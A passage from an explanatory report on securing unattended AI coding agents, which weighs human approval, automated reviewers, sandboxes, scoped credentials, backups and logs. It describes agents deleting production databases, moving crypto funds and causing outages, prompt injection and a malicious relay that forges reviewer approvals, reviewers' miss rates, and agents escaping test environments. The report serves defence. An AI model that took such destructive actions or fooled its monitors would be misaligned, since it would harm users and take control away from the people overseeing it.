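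### Runaway bills and interrupted work

An agent can also do harm by repeating an action that would be harmless if done once. Halamish and Tokarev describe a coding agent that kept retrying a failed step and spent $4,200 in three hours because it had no mechanism to stop. At that rate, it would spend $11,200 in an eight-hour night. They also report users of OpenClaw, another agent program, who paid $200 a month for subscriptions while their agents ran up $1,000 to $5,000 a day in API costs.

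The collection's most expensive examples are three bills of $47,000 each, all from endless loops. One came from an agent that made 2.3 million API calls over a weekend. The collection lists the three as separate incidents, but a research program, a group of cooperating agents and a data-processing loop are very unlikely to have all cost the same amount. Some may be retellings of the same incident.

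Long loops are expensive partly because the harness sends the accumulated context with each request. If every step adds k tokens, the total input over N requests is

k + 2k + … + Nk = kN(N + 1)/2.

If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context, 100 steps require about 5 million input tokens and 200 steps about 20 million. Doubling the length of the session roughly quadruples the input. Actual bills usually grow more slowly, because many providers charge less for repeated text and harnesses shorten long contexts. But an estimate of a night's cost based on the first ten minutes can still be far too low.

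An agent's actions can also lose the user money, beyond what the model itself charges. One user asked Claude Code to close a single position on a cryptocurrency exchange. According to the user's report, which Halamish and Tokarev summarise, the agent moved about 1,446 USDT (a currency pegged to the US dollar), nearly all that was available, into another of the user's trading accounts. After the transfer, the user still had the money, but it was in an account used for riskier trades.

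Agents can take services offline too. Halamish and Tokarev cite a press report that an internal coding agent at Amazon deleted and recreated part of a production environment while trying to solve a problem. This caused an outage of about 13 hours in a system customers use to analyse their cloud costs.

The model can also become unavailable while the agent is working. Many tasks involve removing an old version of something before creating the new one. If the endpoint fails just after the agent deletes a test environment, the laptop has no instructions for building the replacement. A person at the keyboard could finish the job by hand, but in an unattended session it may stay half-finished until morning.

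An account suspension has the same effect but can last longer. Relay customers are especially exposed because their requests run on resold accounts, which model developers forbid. A relay operator who never reads or changes anything can still lose those accounts without warning. Cyera's categories don't cover work that stopped halfway, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

Automated review can itself interrupt an agent partway through a change. For example, an agent may temporarily switch off a setting and then try to restore it. If Claude Code refuses the second action because the reviewer's verdict is missing, the setting stays off.

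### When nobody can reconstruct what happened

After an accident, the user needs to know which action caused the damage and what else the agent touched. The three deletion cases are unusually well documented, but each relies heavily on the account of the person who suffered the loss. Antipov says that nobody has independently confirmed the number of files lost in September. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer's Reddit post has since disappeared.

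Crane published the agent's written "confession" and treated it as evidence of which rules the agent had broken. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text in its context, and can give a plausible reason even if that reason played no part in the original action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution for this reason. The deletion call is better established, because Railway confirms that its system received and executed it.

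Errors in later accounts make the record less reliable. Smith's AWS key is one such error. Another is in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026), which says that Anthropic operates Cursor, although the two are separate companies. A month after Railway reported a full recovery, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data. Accounts of obscure cases may contain similar mistakes, since even this well-known case entered a research collection with the wrong outcome.

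An agent can also destroy the evidence. In September, the script damaged the Git history that would normally have shown what had changed. A log kept in a folder the agent can write to is vulnerable in the same way, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

Delay adds to the difficulty. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that organisations take hours or even days to detect and respond to agent incidents. By then, an agent may have taken hundreds more steps, and other people may have changed the same files. The Alliance also identifies tracing agents' actions as a weakness.

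With a relay, even a complete log on the user's machine may not show what caused the damage. If the developer found her invoices gone and a deletion command in the log, the command could be a mistake by the model she chose, a mistake by a weaker model substituted for it, or something the relay's operator inserted.

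## Would asking a person to approve each action help?

If the developer went back to approving every command, she would see each one before it ran, whoever had written it. People disagree about how much that would protect her. Some argue that her approval is the last check before an irreversible action, and that she knows better than any software what she meant to happen. Others argue that people approve almost everything, so an agent running unattended in a sandbox is safer than one running outside it with a person approving its commands.

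The first view is about what a careful person could catch. Most of the evidence concerns the second view, which is about what people catch in practice.

### What the approval rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported a figure of 97%. The company attributes the high acceptance rate to approval fatigue, in which people who face dozens of prompts a day stop paying close attention to them.

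A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, though. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. OpenAI says the automated reviewer in Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests that reach it.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts. Some of that gap must come from taste, since a developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also stopped some prompts from appearing by writing a rule that pre-approved some shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had pre-approved programs such as Python, which can run almost anything, so their sessions are much less supervised than they look, even in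 Manual mode.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but by watching its work and stepping in rather than approving each step.

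That works when an agent drifts slowly in the wrong direction. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose database disappeared in nine seconds.

### What people catch when someone plants a bad action

To measure how much attention people pay to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

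The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Having a person check everything after auto mode would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, an improvement of about half a percentage point.

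Anthropic published these results while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and a developer protecting her own invoices might read more carefully. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 14% and 89%.

Human reviewers did better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

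Much of the shortfall came from one fairly innocent action, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group approved. They approved the other six actions 32% of the time. Still, about a third let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and the same share let it read private messages.

Two differences probably explain why these people did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action's consequences in plain language instead of showing a shell command. And more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave participants a reason to keep reading the prompts. A normal coding session is more like Anthropic's experiment, with one bad command after dozens of good ones.

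Yan also let some participants set standing rules in advance, such as never allowing deletions. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests.

Practitioners' own accounts fit these results. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves favorably in such surveys, so they are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

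However, 76.6% of them said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee, who described an agent that had asked to delete the whole C drive, questions such requests and prefers to carry out any justified deletion by hand. Human approval is most likely to help in cases like this, where the action is drastic and the prompt makes that obvious.

Reviewing code is harder than reviewing commands. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the supplied checks, but participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They caught and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

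A relay could put the developer in the same position by weakening an edit on its way to her laptop. She would see the weakened edit and might well approve it with confidence.

These studies suggest that a person who sees few prompts would do better than one who sees many. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy classed only 0.8% of the actions it sampled as irreversible. If only those actions needed approval, the developer would get one prompt for every 125 actions. But the harness would first have to detect which actions are irreversible, and this can be difficult. For example, the Prisma command that emptied a live database looked like a comparison.

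### A second model as the reviewer

Automated review is meant to check each risky action without wearing people out with approval requests. Auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March, works in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. So neither the agent nor text planted in a file can persuade the reviewer to approve an action. But the reviewer also can't tell where the agent got a particular name or address. It might see the agent cancel a job without knowing whether the agent had looked up which job to cancel or guessed.

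After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide instead. In a scripted run, where there is nobody to ask, it stops.

OpenAI says Auto-review in Codex changes who reviews actions without granting more permissions, because the sandbox keeps the same limits. It also says sessions using Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than those in manual mode.

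Anthropic published three error rates in March:

| Test set | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked although harmless | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Allowed | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

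OpenAI's reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*.

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a large improvement for people who had been skipping permissions, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In August, after publishing the experiment with the testers, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

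By then, Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, had inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic had used the findings to strengthen the reviewer. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work and because it leaves out sessions that the systems didn't flag.

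Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. Auto mode's reviewer explains little of Claude's result, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Codex's reviewer made a much larger difference, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded in full access mode, which runs without the reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly after the tests.

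Independent researchers found much higher error rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in three coding harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went outside the permitted scope and blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted ones.

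The tasks were deliberately vague, which helps explain why these figures seem to conflict with Anthropic's. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old test files for a range of tickets but doesn't say that it may delete only the user's own files. Of the 143 actions that went out of bounds, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Nobody had told the reviewer these rules either, so it could hardly enforce them.

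The developer has an advantage over the agent here because she knows which files belong to her colleagues, even if she forgot to say so. She could refuse the deletion if the approval prompt made clear whose files they were.

She could also write the rule down. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the reviewers approved only 8% to 26% of the same out-of-scope actions and blocked only 2% or 3% of the permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

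A stronger reviewing model was no substitute for this. It didn't reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one (out of 24), but only because the stronger model declined to answer any of the requests that reached its second stage, and the harness treats a missing answer as a refusal.

### When the verdict passes through the router

These error rates apply only if the reviewer's verdict reaches the laptop unchanged. Fu and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with a router that alters responses.

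The researchers wrote 400 harmful tool calls by hand, divided equally between running malicious code, introducing bugs, leaking private data and bringing in compromised software. They tested each call in three real bug-fixing tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration. To make the runs comparable, they recorded a normal session, replayed it through their own router and altered one response. The alterations ranged from crude to subtle. Everything ran in isolated containers.

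No harness stopped an altered action in any of the ten configurations. These included the most permissive setting of each harness, but also the planning modes of Claude Code and OpenCode, the standard preset in Codex, and automated review in Claude Code and Cursor.

The reviewers failed because their own traffic passed through the same router. The router handles a verdict like any other response, so an operator who can change a command can also return a well-formed approval for it.

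This explanation fits Cursor less well. Fu and colleagues say that review requests passed through the router in every configuration that had a reviewer, but Cursor's documentation says its reviewer runs on the company's own servers. The Cursor result therefore needs confirmation before anyone treats it as proof that a reviewer on a separate route would fail.

The result also doesn't measure how much damage the actions would have done. Fu and colleagues counted an action as stopped only if the harness refused it before it ran. If an altered command ran in a sandbox without network access and failed to send anything, it would still count as a success for the router.

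The developer would have had trouble noticing the attack from the finished work. When the researchers used the crudest alterations with four different models, the agents' success rate on the original tasks fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so in most cases an agent that would have fixed the bug still did.

### A reviewer on a separate route

Fu and colleagues next added checks that the router couldn't reach. In one set of runs, a reviewing model, reached through a direct connection to its provider, judged each call. In another, a simple program on the user's side permitted a call only if every web address and software package in it was on an allowlist of approved names.

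| Check | Altered actions stopped | Harmless actions as a share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as reviewer | 40–64% | 21–26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash as reviewer | 39–62% | 9–14% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code as reviewer | 40–50% | 41–53% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus as reviewer | 51–64% | 15–20% |

The ranges cover the four degrees of subtlety. Three of the four reviewers stopped 62% to 64% of the crudest alterations, but only 39% to 51% of the subtlest.

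The last column shows the share of blocked actions that were harmless, which is different from the share of harmless actions that were blocked. With Kimi as the reviewer, for instance, the worst condition produced 582 wrong refusals and 513 correct ones, so a developer who came back to that session would find that more than half of the refusals were mistakes.

A separate route raised the success rate from zero to roughly half. It couldn't do much better with these reviewers, because a reviewer judges whether a call looks harmful and can't tell whether the model wrote it. Edits to existing files also never reached the reviewer. They made up 49 of the 400 harmful calls, so even a perfect reviewer would have stopped at most 88%. The allowlist checks even less, only addresses and package names, so it can reject an unfamiliar package but would miss a bug in the invoicing code.

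Fu and colleagues tested these extra checks only on Claude Code, with one main model, and ran each combination of task and harmful call once. They wrote the harmful calls themselves, so the percentages don't predict how many real attacks a reviewer would stop. They also didn't use Anthropic's own reviewing model on a direct connection, which might have done better.

The study's largest gap is that it tested no mode in which a person approves each step. It excluded Claude Code's Manual mode in order to measure automated behaviour. The finding that none of the native modes it tested stopped anything is therefore not evidence against human approval.

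A person may do better than a reviewer whose verdict the relay controls, because a developer's "no" doesn't pass through the relay. The approval prompt also shows her the command the harness is about to run, including any change the relay has made. But the explanation next to the command does come through the relay, and the operator can rewrite it to match the changed command, so she would have to judge the command itself.

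If she caught 13.6% of altered commands, as Anthropic's testers did, she would approve about six on average before refusing one. That refusal might help by prompting her to leave the relay, but an operator who wants her cloud key needs only one command to succeed.

An automated reviewer looks more promising, provided that it connects through a separate address and key and takes the developer's instructions directly from her laptop. However, this sends part of her work to another company. Customers who use a relay because they can't get official access may also find that a second relay buys from the same supplier as the first. A reviewing model on the developer's own machine would avoid both problems, if the machine can run one that is good enough.

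### Which harms approval can catch

Approval works best when the harm is visible in the prompt and the action doesn't fit the task. An attentive developer could refuse to let the agent install an unfamiliar package or upload a file to a strange address. At PocketOS, a person who read the request to delete a storage volume could reasonably have asked why a routine job in a test environment needed it. Auto mode's rules might have stopped that agent earlier, because they require the reviewer to block a search for other credentials after a login fails.

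The other two deletions would have been harder to catch. A comparison of database structures looks harmless. The developer who lost 48,000 files had asked the agent to rebuild its test copy, so a request to delete the old copy would have seemed reasonable.

Approving each action doesn't protect the context that the relay has already received. The harness sends the first request before there is any action to approve, and even in Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can then read files without asking.

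Adding approval prompts for reading files might not help much either. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, although 61.7% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data. Reading a file can't damage it, which makes the request feel safe. But with a relay, letting the agent read the settings file also sends the file's contents to the relay's operator.

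She can't take the key back by refusing the next command. She also can't learn from approval requests that the relay has substituted a cheaper model or inflated the bill, since neither involves an action on her laptop. She won't get a request if the operator copies the cloud key from the context and uses it from another computer, either.

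## Which controls limit the damage on the user's side?

Fixing a rounding error doesn't require a cloud key. The developer's key is at risk only because it is in the same folder as the code. If she ran the session on a copy of the folder without the settings file, no command, whoever wrote it, could reveal the key.

These controls restrict what the agent can reach, so they don't depend on a person or a model recognising a bad action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher at the company tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code ordinary-looking instructions that included sending the colleague's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that the only reliable defences were blocking the outgoing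 connection and keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

Network limits can't keep an agent's context from the operator of a hostile endpoint. The agent can't work without its endpoint, so the limits have to leave that connection open, and the harness sends the context over it with each request. The developer therefore has to keep secrets where the agent can't read them.

### Sandboxes and disposable machines

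A sandbox protects the files that a task doesn't need. The developer can share only the invoicing folder with the sandbox, so that a command can't open her other projects or the folder that holds her cloud keys. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. An agent could send private files to a stranger if its network access weren't limited, and it could escape the sandbox and gain network access if its file access weren't.

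Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, so a developer who would have seen 50 prompts would see eight. The figure doesn't show how many accidents sandboxing prevented. But fewer prompts might make the remaining ones more useful, because Anthropic's testers refused more of the dangerous commands early in a session than after 50 prompts.

Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the laptop. Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files and connections. A lightweight sandbox or an ordinary container uses the laptop's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has a separate kernel. gVisor handles most of a container's requests itself instead of passing them to the laptop's kernel.

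Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if the user sets them up correctly. However, gVisor can slow programs that constantly open and close files, as a large test suite may well do, by a factor of 10 to 200. Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds, so it is practical to create a new machine for each session and delete it afterwards.

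Some sandboxes restrict only the commands the agent runs, not the harness. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes this arrangement in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to restrict each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval can lead this process to run a command without restrictions. If the developer puts the whole harness in a virtual machine, no part of the harness can let a command run outside that machine.

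She also has to be careful about what she shares with the machine. In the September accident, links inside a test folder led to the live project. Anthropic warns that software enforcing folder limits must work out where a link leads before it checks the path, or the agent can follow the link out of the permitted folder. A virtual machine that held only the test copy would have contained the accident by keeping the live project out of reach.

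An overlay filesystem stores the agent's changes in a separate layer, so when the session ends, the developer can inspect the repaired code and then apply or discard it. The sandbox can't protect her from a change she accepts. If the new code contains a hidden weakness, like those Luo and colleagues inserted into fixes for Django, applying it adds the weakness to her real invoicing program.

### Network access to named destinations only

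A network limit usually relies on a proxy, a program that all outgoing connections have to pass through. The proxy checks each destination against a list of approved names and blocks connections to any others. If planted text told the invoicing agent to send a file to a stranger's server, the connection would fail.

Approving an address can permit more than the user expects. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect only to approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. An outside report showed that a planted file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any request that didn't carry the session's own token, and now treats approving an address as granting access to every function available there.

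Anthropic also warns that its standard proxy doesn't look inside encrypted connections, so a program can sometimes reach a server that isn't on the allowlist. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more, but it is harder to set up and is another program that can read everything sent through it.

The invoicing test needs no network access once the developer has installed the program's packages, so she could let the harness connect to the endpoint but block network access for the agent's commands. This would prevent any command prompted by planted text from sending the key to a stranger. A relay could still insert a command to print the settings file, and the harness would send the output back to the relay.

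### Credentials the agent never sees

Removing the settings file from the folder removes one key, but the agent may still be able to read others. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a project can expose credentials. Its list of files to exclude covers .env files, cloud configuration, private keys and tokens for publishing packages. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, documentation from an open-source project, says that even in a sandbox, the agent's file-reading tool will bring a secret in the project folder into the context.

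Keys can also reach the agent through environment variables, which a program inherits from the shell that started it. A developer may have set one months ago and forgotten about it. Magpie's setup starts the agent through a wrapper that removes any variable that looks like a credential.

Some tasks require access to an account. To have the agent test the invoice upload, for example, the developer could use a broker, a program that holds the key outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request to the broker, which adds the key and forwards the request to the cloud service. The key never enters the agent's context, so the relay can't copy it.

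The relay could still misuse the key during the session by inserting a request for the broker to forward. A broker that forwards every request would forward one to delete stored invoices, so the key's permissions have to be narrow. If the key can only add files to a test folder, an inserted request can do little more than upload junk. The token at PocketOS had far broader permissions than its purpose required.

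*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies including the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends credentials that expire when the job finishes. The thieves in the Dragos study tested some stolen keys within hours, so a key that lasted 30 minutes might have expired by then. A short lifetime helps less against a relay operator, who could search the traffic automatically and use a key within seconds, but it still prevents a key copied today from working next month.

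Claude Cowork combines several of these ideas. The user's credentials stay outside its virtual machine, which receives a token with limited permissions for a single session. If something goes wrong, the user can cancel that token without replacing her credentials.

### Rules that refuse certain actions

A fixed rule on the laptop can block an action without calling a model, so the relay can't forge the result the way it can forge a model reviewer's verdict that passes through it. But a rule can check only for what its writer anticipated, and the allowlist that Fu and colleagues tested stopped fewer than half of the altered actions.

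*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. The program compares all the text in the call's arguments, including text inside nested structures, with 22 patterns for risks such as opening password files or sending out large amounts of data. It then checks the call against the user's own policies and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. If a call is too deeply nested to examine fully, the program treats it as suspicious.

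| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 attacks | All blocked |
| 500 harmless tool calls | 6 false alarms (1.2%) |
| Delay over 1,000 calls | Median of 8.3 milliseconds; 99% took no more than 23.1 milliseconds |

The delay is negligible compared with the one to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. The blocking rate is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues chose the 48 attacks themselves from known techniques, and they acknowledge that the rules may miss new variants. Even with a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, a program that misses 6% of attacks would have about a one-in-twenty chance of blocking all 48.

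The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of work. All six false alarms came from legitimate database queries that resembled a common attack because they used the word "OR". An agent that mostly writes such queries would probably have a rate far above 1.2%, while one that fixes rounding errors might have no false alarms. The program holds high-risk calls for up to five minutes while it waits for a reviewer, but no reviewer is present in an unattended session.

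Rules about commands can also miss a dangerous action if the agent puts it in a script, as the agent in the September case did, because the command that starts the script may contain nothing suspicious. A sandbox's restrictions would still apply to whatever the script did.

### Backups that the agent's credentials can't delete

If an agent must have write access to important data, only a separate copy protects against a bad change. PocketOS recovered its data only because Railway kept backups that the customer's token couldn't access.

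The developer could similarly have a second cloud account copy her invoices every night, using credentials that she never stores on the laptop. The agent could then delete the originals but not the copies. A delay before permanent deletion gives similar protection, as long as the agent's credentials don't let it shorten the delay.

How often she backs up also matters, because she loses everything that changed after the last backup. With nightly backups, that would be about a day's invoices at most.

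*Claude Code*, a university guide from the Gnosis Research Center, recommends saving code changes to version control early and often, which makes ordinary mistakes easy to undo. But Git normally keeps its history inside the project folder, and the September script damaged the history along with the files. The developer also needs a copy of the repository on another machine, and the agent shouldn't hold a credential that can overwrite that copy.

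Backups don't help with theft. They can restore deleted invoices, but they can't make copied invoices private again.

### Caps on spending and running time

A spending cap sets a known maximum on the bill. The agent that spent $4,200 in three hours was spending about $23 a minute, so a $50 cap would have stopped it in a little over two minutes.

The developer needs a limit on total usage as well as on the request rate. The AEGIS program allows 100 requests a minute, which adds up to 288,000 over a 48-hour weekend. This is about an eighth of the 2.3 million calls that one looping agent reportedly made in a weekend, but it could still cost thousands of dollars.

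A relay reports its own token usage, and some relays have reported far more tokens than the customer sent. A cap based on the relay's figures would still limit the user's bill, but inflated figures would use it up early and stop the work. If she pays in advance, the most she can lose directly to the relay is her remaining balance. The harness can also limit the number of steps and the running time without relying on the relay's figures.

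Time limits help against endless loops and leave an agent less time to follow planted instructions. They do little against damage that happens as fast as the PocketOS deletion. A limit can also stop an agent halfway through a change, which matters much less if the agent is working on a disposable copy.

### Logs and canaries

After an accident, the developer will want a log that the agent couldn't alter. The simplest way to keep one is to send each record to another machine as the session runs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs. They describe a hypothetical update agent that deletes firewall logs because a user slipped the request into an ordinary maintenance instruction.

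The AEGIS program also makes changes to its log detectable. It links the records with

hₙ = SHA-256(dₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁),

where dₙ is record number n, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and SHA-256 is a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing an old record makes that fingerprint and all the later ones wrong. The chain doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole file. If someone cut off only the newest records, the rest would still form a valid chain. The latest fingerprint therefore needs to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

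When an agent connects through a relay, the most useful record is a copy of what the harness sent and received, because it shows which files and credentials the relay's operator could have read. A small proxy on the developer's own machine can log this traffic. The log contains every secret that entered the context, so it needs as much protection as the secrets themselves.

Isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies evaluating Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't see inside its virtual machine. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can collect afterwards, but says these aren't the same as live monitoring.

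A canary credential, a decoy key that triggers an alert when used, might reveal whether the operator copied a key and used it elsewhere, which logs on the laptop can't show. The developer could put one in the settings file in place of the real cloud key, in the format the invoicing program expects. If she used a different canary for each endpoint, she could tell from an alert which connection had leaked, but not which company along the route was responsible. Someone could still read the key without triggering an alert.

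### The invoicing session with the controls in place

The following table shows the invoicing task with approvals off and the harness running in a disposable virtual machine that can connect only to the endpoint. In the honest case, the agent makes a serious mistake or follows planted text. In the hostile case, the operator reads the context and inserts its own commands.

| What is at stake | Main protection | Loss with an honest endpoint | Loss with a hostile endpoint |
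|---|---|---|---|
| Other files on the laptop | Virtual machine | None | None |
| The project's files | Working on a copy | The session's work | The session's work |
| Privacy of the source code | None | The provider receives what the agent reads | The operator can keep or sell anything in the folder |
| Cloud key and stored invoices, with the real key in the folder | Network limit; separate backup | Probably none, unless someone steals the key from the provider | The key, the privacy of every invoice it can open, and changes since the last backup |
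| Cloud key and stored invoices, with a canary in the folder | Keeping the real key elsewhere | None | None; she may get an alert |
| The fix itself | Her own review of the code | The model may have made an error | The operator may have added a weakness |
| Money | Spending cap | Up to the cap | Up to the cap |

Where she keeps the cloud key matters more than the network limit, as the two rows about the key show. If the endpoint's operator is honest, the limit protects the invoices even if the agent reads the real key. But it can't stop a hostile operator from using a copy of the key elsewhere.

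None of these controls keeps the source code private, because the agent has to read the code to repair it. If the code is confidential, the developer needs an endpoint she can trust with it.

The entries for the virtual machine assume that the agent can't escape it. AI agents, including some of Anthropic's models, have broken out of test environments, so the developer should combine several controls rather than rely on one. These work best together if they fail for different reasons. For example, an automated reviewer reached through the relay adds little protection against the relay. A backup in another account still works if the sandbox, the rules and the reviewer have all failed.

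In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) divides agent systems into seven layers and argues for layered controls because a control at one layer can't detect an attack at another. A control can still limit the harm from an attack it doesn't detect. For example, a sandbox can't tell that a model has followed planted instructions, but it can keep the resulting command from reaching other files.

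In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had tested only 278 of these pairings and found strong protection in 32. The untested safeguards may still work, but these results are a good reason not to depend on any one of them.

### What official guidance requires

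The Australian Signals Directorate published the fullest official advice jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. The guidance recommends most of the controls described above, including minimal access, lists of forbidden actions, limits on resource use and ways to undo changes.

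The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions before an agent carries them out. Their examples are resetting systems, making outgoing network connections and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A person should also approve any request to delete logs.

Read literally, the rule about outgoing connections would stop a coding agent every time it contacted its model. It is more practical to read the rule as saying that a person should approve the list of destinations in advance. The model's endpoint would be on that list, so its operator would still receive the agent's context.

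The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is much stricter than current practice and would rule out running an agent in a folder with real invoices or a working cloud key, even with a reputable provider.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the broader advice that a person should review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly those that affect other people or third-party services. The agency was responding to a news report about an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes, and then couldn't reverse the change. Approval fatigue would probably make this advice less effective.

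The main project on the subject at NIST, the US standards agency, is *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which will adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI. It doesn't yet specify when a person has to approve an agent's action. In October 2026, single-agent and multi-agent systems were still only proposed use cases, and the detailed outline NIST had released for discussion covered predictive AI.

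OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, drew on more than 100 experts for its list of the ten main risks to agent systems. OWASP's advice on planted instructions, as summarised by the security company Aikido, is to limit what tools can do, filter suspicious text and require human approval for changes of goal or high-impact actions. The agencies' position is similar. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* acknowledges that many developers instead run agents with automatic approval and all of the developer's own permissions.

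An unattended session can still follow the advice on high-impact actions if the agent stops before taking one. The invoicing agent could edit code and run tests all night, then wait until morning for permission to publish the code or delete anything in the cloud. The agencies also recommend that an agent stop by default in uncertain cases and refer the decision to a person.

### What to do after suspected exposure

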